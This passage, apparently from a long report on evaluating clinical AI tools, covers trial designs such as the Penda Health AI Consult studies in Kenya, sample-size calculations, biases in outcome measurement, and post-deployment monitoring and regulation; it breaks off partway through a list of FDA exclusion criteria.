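Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had planned only to show that AI was not worse by 20% or more, and the upper limit of 18% fell just within that margin. In interim results, AI had reduced the reading workload by 44% (ecancer, 2026). Even if screening with AI only matches reading by two radiologists, the lower workload leaves radiologists time for other patients.

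It is uncertain how much the higher sensitivity benefits patients. The published rates imply that AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, but that only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Without AI support, most of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening, when some would have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm. Encouragingly, the gain in sensitivity was for invasive cancers rather than cancers still confined to where they began, and fewer large tumours appeared between screenings (38 compared with 48). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

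MASAI also used much more modern software than the earlier studies, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing the radiologists' work. But software in the trial took over part of the reading without making screening less accurate. By contrast, a prompt on every image doesn't reduce the radiologists' reading unless they trust it enough to look less carefully, which is dangerous if the prompt is wrong.

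### The case for automating more

If doctors respond to only half of a tool's correct alerts, an automatic response could double the number of patients the tool helps. Doctors' judgement can also make the result worse. In the first trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians who used it.

Whether automation is worthwhile depends on the tool's accuracy. Suppose doctors act on half of the correct alerts and 10% of the false ones, while an automatic system acts on every alert.

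| Of 100 alerts | Doctors decide | Automatic action | Extra unnecessary actions per extra patient helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 correct, 88 false | 6 needed, 9 unnecessary | 12 needed, 88 unnecessary | 13 |
| 50 correct, 50 false | 25 needed, 5 unnecessary | 50 needed, 50 unnecessary | 1.8 |

With the less accurate tool, automation makes sense for a blood test but probably not for strong antibiotics. With the more accurate one, it could make sense for many treatments. The case for automation therefore gets stronger as models improve, even if doctors respond to alerts as they do now.

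Trials of autonomous systems show that changing the work around a tool can benefit patients. In 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues tested software that examines photographs of the retina and gives young people with diabetes a result during their clinic visit, without an eye specialist. Everyone offered this test completed it, compared with 22% of those who were told to see a specialist. The software removed the need for a separate screening appointment, which most patients had missed. But only 64% of those with an abnormal result then went to a specialist, so follow-up became the main obstacle.

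Automated insulin delivery goes further because the system also carries out the treatment. A sensor measures glucose, software calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. In a six-month trial by Sue Brown and colleagues (2019), people with type 1 diabetes who used such a system increased the share of time their glucose was within the target range from 61% to 71%. In the comparison group, it stayed at 59%. Glucose is a close proxy for later complications, and the software can detect within minutes whether a dose was too small or too large.

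Sepsis treatment has no such quick and reliable signal, and a mistaken dose of antibiotics is harder to notice. Automation also makes errors more uniform. Doctors might each handle an unusual patient differently, but an automated system will make the same mistake with every similar patient until someone corrects it. For example, the computer block on warfarin delayed drugs that some patients needed.

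### Choosing a design

In the cases with the most promising results, the tool's output reached a person or machine that could take the next step, and the hospital made clear who or what had to take it. SCREEN and the New Jersey programme also tracked what happened after the alerts. This pattern is only suggestive, because these hospitals changed several things together and successful programmes are more likely to attract attention. In the Beijing kidney trial, training improved care about as much without the software as with it, so new routines may sometimes help even without a new tool.

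The choice of design depends on how often the tool is wrong, how harmful a wrong action would be, and who has time to respond.

| Design | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Cheap, easy to remove, and leaves room for facts the software lacks | Staff can ignore it, and it adds to their work |
| Required response | Makes it harder to overlook a patient, and records show who answered | Every false alarm takes time, and staff may click without thinking |
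| Automatic action, such as a call to a team | Does not depend on a busy doctor noticing the alert | The team needs spare capacity, and false alarms can use it up |
| Replacing a reader | Frees skilled staff even if accuracy only stays the same | One fewer person can catch the software's mistakes |
| Automating a longer stretch | Removes waits and handovers that defeat a good output | Errors can travel further before anyone notices them |

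A hospital can combine these designs within one tool. For example, a moderate sepsis score could automatically order a lactate test, a high score could call a nurse to the bedside, and a doctor could still decide on antibiotics. The lactate result would give the doctor new information, which a second pop-up would not. But if faster test results only created a queue for the doctor, the hospital would have the same problem as in LungIMPACT.

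## Running a trial that measures the end goal

A hospital that has settled how staff will respond to a tool still has to find out whether patients do better with it. A tool's apparent benefit can depend on what researchers measure. In one study in Kenya, clinicians made fewer errors when they used a tool, but a second study of the same tool, a randomised trial, found no clear benefit for patients.

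The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who treats patients independently after three years of study and an internship. Whenever the officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the language model GPT-4o checks it. A green tick means the model found no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red message appears if the model detects a serious problem. The officer has to acknowledge the message but can leave the decision unchanged.

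NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* gives the example of an officer who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a sound that can indicate a heart defect and referred him to a specialist.

### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial covering almost 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to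 18%).

The published figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* calls the error rates unusually high and the measure of diagnostic errors non-standard, so the improvement may be inflated. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. But random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

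A bigger problem is that the panel saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, typically about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490. If an officer had always told parents when to bring a child back but started writing it down only after an alert, the notes would contain one fewer error, but the child's care would be the same.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, and fewer than 40% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool and 4.3% of those seen without it did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

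### The trial of patients' outcomes

The randomised trial began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

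The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians independently judged each reported problem. Neither the research assistants nor the physicians knew which patients' clinicians had the tool.

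Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted estimate suggests that the tool reduced the odds of failure by about a quarter.

This can happen when patients are spread unevenly across clinics, as in SCREEN, where they were spread unevenly across periods. Suppose the failure rate without the tool is 1% at one clinic and 4% at another, and the tool reduces both by a fifth. If three-quarters of the patients with the tool attend the second clinic and three-quarters of those without it attend the first, the overall failure rates are 2.6% with the tool and 1.75% without it.

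The Kenyan clinics had an uneven split between patients whose clinicians had the tool and those whose clinicians did not. At the largest, Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues do not report failure rates for each clinic, so this imbalance is only a likely explanation. Differences between clinicians may also have contributed, because a few clinicians with many patients and many failures can strongly affect the raw rates.

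The adjusted estimate is the better guide because it compares patients within similar settings. The tool appeared beneficial at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

### Where the effect faded

The trial also measured several steps between the alert and the patient's recovery.

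| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The red alert gives sound advice | 92% of 1,000 reviewed alerts were definitely or mostly safe and appropriate |
| The clinician follows it | 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly, 23.2% not at all |
| The notes show a suitable diagnosis | Better with the tool (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36) |
| The notes show a suitable treatment plan | Better with the tool (odds ratio 1.71, interval 1.25 to 2.34) |
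| Patients with a fever receive antibiotics correctly | 42% with the tool, 46% without it (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.48 to 1.55) |
| Adults receive a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% with the tool, 5.5% without it (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.67 to 1.08) |
| Treatment fails within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08) |

Much of the good advice was lost when clinicians responded to the alerts. Expert reviewers considered the response unjustified in 72% of cases. The notes still improved, but the trial found no matching improvement in the treatments it checked. The fever comparison involved only 315 patients, so it could have missed a sizeable change. The blood pressure comparison included more than 5,500 adults and gives little reason to think the tool found many overlooked cases.

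### Did AI Consult help patients?

The trial makes a large benefit unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool led to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. That range includes no effect, which would be consistent with the unchanged treatments.

The data are also consistent with a small benefit, which could be worth having. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so five fewer failures per 1,000 visits would mean 2,000 fewer a year. At four cents per patient, the language model would cost about $16,000 a year, not counting software development and staff time. Antibiotic spending was also about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, though this analysis was not planned in advance.

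Some features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Before introducing the language model, Penda already had regular audits and rule-based reminders, and officers followed national guidelines for some common conditions more than 90% of the time. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this left less room for improvement. But physicians in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, so by their standard there was still plenty of room. Treatment failed for only about 2% of patients, however, so most of those errors had no consequence that anyone noticed within two weeks, and correcting them could not improve the trial's main outcome by much. Many people who visit a primary care clinic have illnesses that get better with little treatment, as the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* explains.

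Two weeks is also too short to detect some benefits. If an officer had sent the boy with the heart defect home, his cold would probably have cleared up and his parents might have told the caller he was well. In that case, his visit would have counted as a success. Longer follow-up would matter most for conditions such as high blood pressure, but the tool did not lead to more diagnoses of it, so a large delayed benefit from diagnosing it is unlikely.

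The way Penda introduced the tool may matter more. In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians often left problems uncorrected after a red alert, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group without the tool, where the software recorded alerts but did not show them. The trial introduced no extra incentives to follow the advice, so it did not measure what the tool would achieve with a new round of coaching.

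Clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult. In the earlier study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used it, so they were apparently avoiding some mistakes before it flagged them. If Penda assigned new groups for the trial, many clinicians in the comparison group had used AI Consult only days before.

Penda can reasonably keep a cheap tool that improves notes and has shown no sign of harm, but it does not yet have grounds to tell patients that the tool makes them more likely to recover.

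### How many patients a trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few tools of any kind halve the rate of bad outcomes. A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would still be a very good result, and the number of patients needed in each group to detect it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the failure rate without the tool and *p*₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the usual 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With these rates:

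*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ **10,800**

This would be enough if the trial randomly assigned individual patients. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, because some clinicians are more careful than others or see sicker people. A hundred patients of one officer therefore provide less information than a hundred patients of a hundred officers. The *intra-cluster correlation*, written ρ, measures how similar they are. It is 0 if it makes no difference which clinician a patient sees, and 1 if all patients of the same clinician have the same result. The trial needs more patients by a factor called the design effect:

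design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of patients per clinician. The Kenyan trial had 91. With a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, so each group needs about **20,500** patients. At 91 patients each, that means about 450 clinicians in total, more than four times as many as took part.

Penda could not have solved this by running the trial for longer. As each clinician sees more patients, the information from one group approaches that of *k*/ρ independent patients, where *k* is the number of clinicians and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for patients of the same clinician. With 52 clinicians and a correlation of 0.01, the limit is 5,200, less than half of the 10,800 required. The planners' figures imply a correlation of about 0.0056, which would raise the limit to about 9,300, still too few. Detecting an effect of this size needs more clinicians,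 probably from several organisations.

Smaller benefits are impractical to detect. If treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, the rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.74%. Detecting that drop would take about 43,000 patients in each group, or 81,000 with the same design effect. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still. After outside experts calculated that a trial of such events might need more than 100,000 patients, the researchers and their partners decided not to extend their trial.

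A trial can be much smaller if it enrols patients at higher risk. A fall from 8% to 6% is also a reduction of a quarter, but detecting it takes only about 2,550 patients in each group before adjusting for the design effect. A clinic network could, for example, restrict a trial to newborns and older people with several illnesses. The result would apply only to those patients, but they may be the ones for whom the network most needs an answer.

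### Testing a tool before the trial

A hospital should find avoidable problems before it starts such a trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review, recommends testing a tool on past data, then on data from other places and periods, then in silent mode, and then in a small live study before a randomised trial.

Silent mode can reveal faults that don't show up in stored data. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but only 0.50 on new patients, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the image format and the balance between left and right kidneys had all changed. After they corrected for this, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests. A randomised trial of the original version would have wasted time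 and might have harmed some infants.

During silent mode, a hospital can also measure how often the main outcome occurs and how much it varies between clinicians, then use those figures to calculate the trial's sample size. But *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent mode cannot show whether the tool saves time or changes decisions, because nobody sees the output. Standards for these tests are also loose. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found that hospitals run them in very different ways.

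In the next stage, a few clinicians use the tool with real patients. DECIDE-AI, which 151 experts helped to develop, is a guideline for reporting such studies. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it covers whether the tool is useful and safe, how people interact with it, and how to prepare for a larger trial. Its checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, also includes the intended users, where the tool fits into care, and how it could affect patients' outcomes. A team needs to be able to explain how the tool could affect outcomes before it is ready for an outcome trial.

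Penda's early testing shows the kind of problem that only people at work can reveal:

- The software at first checked the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back, so Penda moved the check to the moment when the clinician finished each field.
- Red alerts about missing details of a patient's history appeared too often, so Penda made the criteria more lenient.
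- Answers became slow once many clinicians used the tool at the same time. Penda discovered this by watching them work, and engineers reduced the average wait to less than three seconds.

A test of GPT-4o's medical knowledge would have missed all of these faults, but any of them could have made a good model useless in the trial. A small live study can't show whether patients benefit. Its purpose is to find and fix faults like these before the trial.

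### Who or what to randomise

Researchers can assign a tool at random to patients, clinicians, wards or days. The best choice depends mainly on how the tool's influence could spread to the control group.

| Assigned at random | Works best if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The output concerns one patient, such as a warning about an electrocardiogram | The same clinicians treat both groups and may apply what they learned from the tool to everyone |
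| Clinicians | Each patient usually sees one clinician | Colleagues exchange advice, and some patients see clinicians from both groups |
| Wards or clinics | The tool changes how a whole team works | There are few groups and they may differ a lot, so the trial needs many more patients |
| Days | Work passes through a shared queue, as in LungIMPACT | Staff keep their habits from one day to the next |

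AI Consult seemed to teach clinicians to avoid mistakes, so assigning it to individual patients would have led the trial to underestimate its benefit. A clinician who had learned from an alert in the morning would have treated comparison patients better in the afternoon. Assigning the tool to clinicians reduced this problem but did not remove it. The researchers had to exclude 306 visits in which patients saw clinicians from both groups, and a software error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool.

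Randomizing whole wards keeps the groups further apart, but the design effect can be very large. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of a warning system based on nurses' notes, with about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units, or roughly 800 per unit. If outcomes within a unit had a correlation of 0.01, the design effect would be about 9, and the 60,000 admissions would provide as much information as about 6,600 independent ones. The trial still found fewer deaths in hospital with the system, 0.55% compared with 0.95% without it. A stepped-wedge design like SCREEN's also depends on a good adjustment for time.

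Whatever the unit of assignment, researchers should balance the groups within each site. If half the clinicians at every clinic have the tool, differences between clinics are much less likely to reverse the raw result.

### A trial that staff rearranged

Staff can unintentionally undo a random assignment. Researchers at the University of Virginia's hospital tested CoMET, a screen that shows each patient's risk of suddenly getting worse and updates it every 15 minutes. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan to randomly choose which rooms on an 85-bed heart ward would have a display, and to choose new rooms every two months. Anyone in the corridor could see which beds had a display.

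The plan assumed that the displays would not influence which patients got which beds. But a nurse who is worried about a patient has a reason to want the extra monitoring. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff moved sicker patients to the beds with displays. This was sensible care, but the groups were no longer comparable.

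An invented example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose 1,000 patients start in ordinary beds and 1,000 in beds with a display, and 100 in each group would suddenly get worse without a display. Staff move 50 patients who worry them from ordinary beds to beds with a display, and 25 of them later get worse. If the researchers exclude everyone who moved, the ordinary beds have 75 cases among 950 patients, or 7.9%.

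| True effect of the display | Cases with a display | Cases in ordinary beds | How the display appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 7.9% | Harmful |
| Prevents a fifth of cases | 8.0% | 7.9% | Useless |

The plan was to stop counting patients towards the main outcome when they changed beds, which would have much the same effect. Keim-Malpass and colleagues had expected to lose 11% of patients because of moves and newly drawn rooms, and enrolled more to make up for it. Extra patients compensate for random losses but cannot correct the bias if the sickest patients are the ones who leave.

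A better analysis would count every patient in the group where they started. In the example, both groups would have a rate of 10% if the display did nothing. If it worked, the patients who moved would make the ordinary group look somewhat better than it should, so the trial would underestimate the benefit but would not make a useful display look harmful. The researchers could also assign the display to individual patients, so that it followed them to any bed, or to whole wards. A few weeks of live testing with a record of every bed move might have revealed the problem before the trial began.

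### Choosing the main outcome

The main outcome should matter to patients, happen often enough to measure, and be something the tool could plausibly change. These aims conflict in primary care. Death and hospital admission matter most, but they affected only 0.3% of patients with AI Consult and 0.4% of those without it. Treatment failure was more common because it combined several events, from a return visit for a cough to a death. A combined outcome can improve when only return visits become rarer, so researchers should report each type of event separately.

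Measures that depend on patients' behaviour can also make worse care look better. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received an unsuitable medicine later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of patients who received only suitable ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may go to another clinic if they do not get one. If a tool persuades clinicians to stop prescribing needless antibiotics, more patients may therefore seek care elsewhere even though their treatment has improved. Having physicians judge each event without knowing the patient's group, as in the Kenyan trial, reduces this problem.

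*AI as an intervention* recommends starting from the patient outcome and working backwards to decide what to build and test. This also identifies what to measure along the way: whether the advice was right, whether clinicians followed it, whether treatment changed, and whether patients recovered. If a trial finds no benefit, these measures show what to fix. Penda, for example, learned from such measures that its clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts.

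Comparisons of answered and unanswered alerts cannot replace the comparison between randomly assigned groups. The 2026 study *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* compared answered and unanswered alerts, so it has the same weakness as the TREWS study. Cardiac arrests were about half as common among patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert (1.06% compared with 2.07%). But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert had little chance of being reassessed first and could easily be counted in the comparison group.

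### When a process measure is enough

Sometimes a trial does not need to measure patients' health, because earlier trials have shown that the treatment improves it. Suppose a vaccine prevents one hospital admission for every 200 people who receive it, and a reminder raises the share of patients vaccinated from 40% to 50%. A trial that counts vaccinations would need about 385 patients in each group. The same reminder would lower admissions by only 0.05 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.95%, so a trial that counts admissions would need about 600,000 patients in each group. The larger trial would mostly repeat what the vaccine trials had already shown.

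This substitution is reasonable only if the tool leads to the same treatment that the earlier trials tested, in similar patients. A reminder that reaches people whom the vaccine protects less well would prevent fewer admissions than calculated. The evidence must also come from trials that changed the process and then measured patients' health. A correlation between a certain kind of care and better health is not enough, because the patients who received that care may have been healthier to begin with.

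Better notes at Penda do not meet this standard. Nobody has shown that improving a clinical officer's notes makes patients recover more often, and the officers' treatment of fever and high blood pressure did not measurably improve when their notes did. Compliance with the sepsis measure SEP-1 does not meet it either, for a similar reason. Earlier cancer diagnosis is a more promising substitute, but only for cancers where earlier treatment is known to help, and only if the diagnosis comes early enough to make a difference.

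A trial that uses a well-supported process measure still has to check for harm. The vaccine trials could not show whether the reminders take time a nurse needs for other patients.

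## Monitoring a tool after deployment and what regulators require

A trial shows how a tool worked for particular patients over a few months. The patients, staff and software can all change afterwards, so a hospital has to keep checking the tool. Comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes and investigating any fall in accuracy can mislead once clinicians act on the predictions, because accuracy can then fall when the tool is helping patients and rise when it is harming them.

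### When a useful tool looks worse

Suppose a warning system flags 100 of 1,000 ward patients. Without a warning, 40 of those 100 would suddenly get worse, as would 10 of the other 900. Staff respond to the flags and prevent 30 of the 40 cases.

| | Nobody sees the warnings | Staff act on the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who get worse | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who get worse | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
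| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The tool has spared 30 people, yet both measures of accuracy are much lower. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh pointed out in 2019 that the better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model seems to deteriorate.

Refitting a deteriorating model on recent data, the usual remedy, could make matters worse here. The refitted model would estimate a 10% risk for patients like the 100. If the system flags only patients above 20%, it would stop flagging them, staff would stop intervening, and the risk would return to 40%. Lenert and colleagues recommend including the treatment in the model, so that it can distinguish patients who were never in danger from those whom staff rescued.

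### When a harmful tool looks better

The opposite case is more dangerous because nothing prompts the hospital to investigate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can happen. In its main example, a hospital wants to spare some dying cancer patients the unpleasant side effects of radiotherapy, so it uses a model to predict who will live longest and treats only those patients. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours also respond best to radiation. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the people it would have helped, and they die sooner, which seems to confirm the model's predictions.

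The harm can occur even when the treatment works equally well in both groups. Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients. In group A, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. In group B, 60% survive with treatment. The hospital has always treated everyone. Then it introduces a model that correctly predicts a lower chance of survival for group A, and doctors stop treating those patients because they consider their cases hopeless.

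| | Everyone treated | Only group B treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 40 | 20 |
| Survivors in group B | 60 | 60 |
| Total survivors | 100 | 80 |
| Deaths in group A | 60 | 80 |
| Deaths in group B | 40 | 40 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 120 |

The AUROC is calculated from pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranks a pair correctly when the survivor is from group B and the patient who died is from group A. If both are from the same group, their scores are equal and the pair counts as half correct.

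- With everyone treated, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The model is right in 60 × 60 = 3,600 of them, and 40 × 60 + 60 × 40 = 4,800 are ties. The AUROC is (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000 = **0.60**.
- With only group B treated, there are 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs. The model is right in 60 × 80 = 4,800, and 20 × 80 + 60 × 40 = 4,000 are ties. The AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600 = **0.71**.

Withholding treatment led to twenty more deaths. It also widened the gap in survival between the groups from 20 percentage points to 40, which made them easier to tell apart, so the model became better at predicting who would die.

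A hospital could also check the model's *calibration*, meaning whether its estimates match what happens. This would help in group A, where the model predicted 40% survival but only 20% of patients survived. But estimates can also stop matching outcomes because a tool helps patients. In the ward example, the system predicted that 40% of flagged patients would get worse, and only 10% did. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to patients. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only where that had no effect.

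The direction of the mismatch is informative because patients in group A did worse than predicted and the flagged patients did better, but a sicker or healthier group of patients could cause the same mismatch. If the hospital refits the model, it will predict 20% survival for group A, and the mismatch that was evidence of harm will disappear.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also work out what a change in AUROC means in each situation.

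| Who gets the treatment once the tool is in use | Who got it before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes two types of patient, a constant mix of patients, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Few hospitals meet those conditions, so the table is a poor guide to any particular tool. It does show that a rule such as "investigate if the AUROC drops below 0.75" will sometimes flag a good tool and miss a bad one.

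### When conditions change

Accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to the tool's influence. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists several, including new clinical practices, different patients, altered data and changes in how staff use the software.

The arrival of COVID-19 was an extreme case. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the original Epic Sepsis Model in four health systems, counting at most one per patient per day.

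| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks before | 10,001 to 10,364 | 863 to 983 | 9% to 10% |
| First | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Second | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Third | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Fourth | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Sixth | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains why a larger share of them had an alert. But the number of alerts also rose, and by the fourth week it was 43% higher than three weeks before the first case. The absence of healthier patients cannot explain that increase. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

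Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Even accurate alerts might have helped little, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics do not treat viruses.

A surge like this is hard to miss, but a hospital also needs to watch for unusually low numbers of alerts. If a laboratory renamed a blood test and a model stopped receiving the results, the model might send fewer alerts, and nurses would have no reason to complain.

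### Keeping a group without the tool

The most reliable way to learn whether a tool still helps is to withhold it from a randomly chosen *holdout group* of patients, clinicians or wards and compare outcomes with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend making this comparison in a cluster-randomised trial.

In the example of the two groups, survival would be 50% in the holdout group and 40% among other patients. By the sample size formula used for the Kenyan trial, a hospital would need about 385 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If it withheld the tool from only one patient in ten, it would need about 220 patients without the tool and 1,950 with it. Fewer patients would go without the tool, but the hospital would need almost three times as many patients in total. Both totals would be higher if the hospital assigned whole wards rather than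 individual patients.

A holdout group also solves the problem of measuring accuracy, because the software can score these patients in silent mode, where its predictions cannot affect their care. In the ward example, 40% of the flagged patients in the holdout group would still get worse. If accuracy falls only where staff see the warnings, the tool may be working, but if it also falls in the holdout group, something is wrong with the model or its data.

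The main objection to a holdout group is ethical, since a hospital that believes a tool helps patients would be withholding it from some of them. The objection is strong once a good trial has shown a benefit, and the hospital could then limit the holdout group to a short period after each major change. It is much weaker for the many tools without such a trial. The Philadelphia ethics board raised the same objection to the trial of the drug-combination block, but later stopped the trial because the block was delaying treatment.

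Small hospitals will seldom have enough patients to detect a realistic effect on deaths using a holdout group. They could pool their results, or at least track measures that respond sooner. The simplest is the percentage of patients of each type who receive the treatment. In the survival example, treatment in group A would drop from 100% to zero within days of the model's introduction, long before anyone could be sure about the effect on deaths. The hospital would still have to study those patients to find out whether the change was good.

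Monitoring should also track workload, including alerts per shift, staff response times and the number of unanswered alerts. These figures come directly from the software's log.

### Checking each new version

An update can change a tool's effect even if the new version is just as accurate. Suppose the new version ranks patients as before but gives everyone a higher score. The AUROC is identical, but more patients pass the old threshold, so nurses have twice as many alerts to answer. Running both versions on the same patients, with the new one in silent mode, would reveal this before the update reached the wards.

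A hospital may not know when a language model tool has been updated, because the product may depend on a general model that another company can change at any time. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect such changes, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One practical method is to run the same few hundred test cases through the tool every week and have a clinician review any answers that differ in substance. The cases should include some that are easy to get dangerously wrong, because the average score can stay the same while the errors move to more serious cases.

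### Deciding in advance when to switch a tool off

Michigan acted only in the fourth week of the surge, and a written rule could have started a review earlier. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9% to 10% of patients across the 24 hospitals had an alert on a given day. A rule requiring a review when that share passed 12% would have triggered one in the third week. A limit on the number of alerts might have triggered a review later, because the number of patients was falling at the same time. This is easy to say in hindsight, and figures from a single hospital fluctuate more than the total for 24.

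Limits that are too tight cause false alarms. If a hospital tests every month whether deaths are higher with the tool, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. It therefore makes sense to have one limit that is easily crossed and starts an investigation, and another that is much harder to cross and switches the tool off. If the second limit had a 0.3% chance of a false alarm per month, it would switch off a harmless tool in about 4% of years.

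Someone also needs the authority to act on the limit. In a talk reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, who heads the nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. The person who can override the tool for one patient may not be the one who can suspend it on a whole ward or decide that it is safe to restart. Schabacker also doubted that requiring a clinician to look at each result offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often clinicians catch serious errors.

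If doctors have come to rely on a tool, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests they may, switching it off could make care worse than it was before the hospital introduced it. A hospital should practise working without the tool so that staff know what to do if they have to stop using it.

### What US regulators require

Hospitals are responsible for much of this monitoring because regulators require little evidence about patients' outcomes. In the United States, manufacturers of most AI devices need only show that a new device is equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device was sold without a trial of patient outcomes, the new one can be too.

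Some decision support needs no clearance at all. A law of 2016 excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) explains:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from sensors and laboratory devices.
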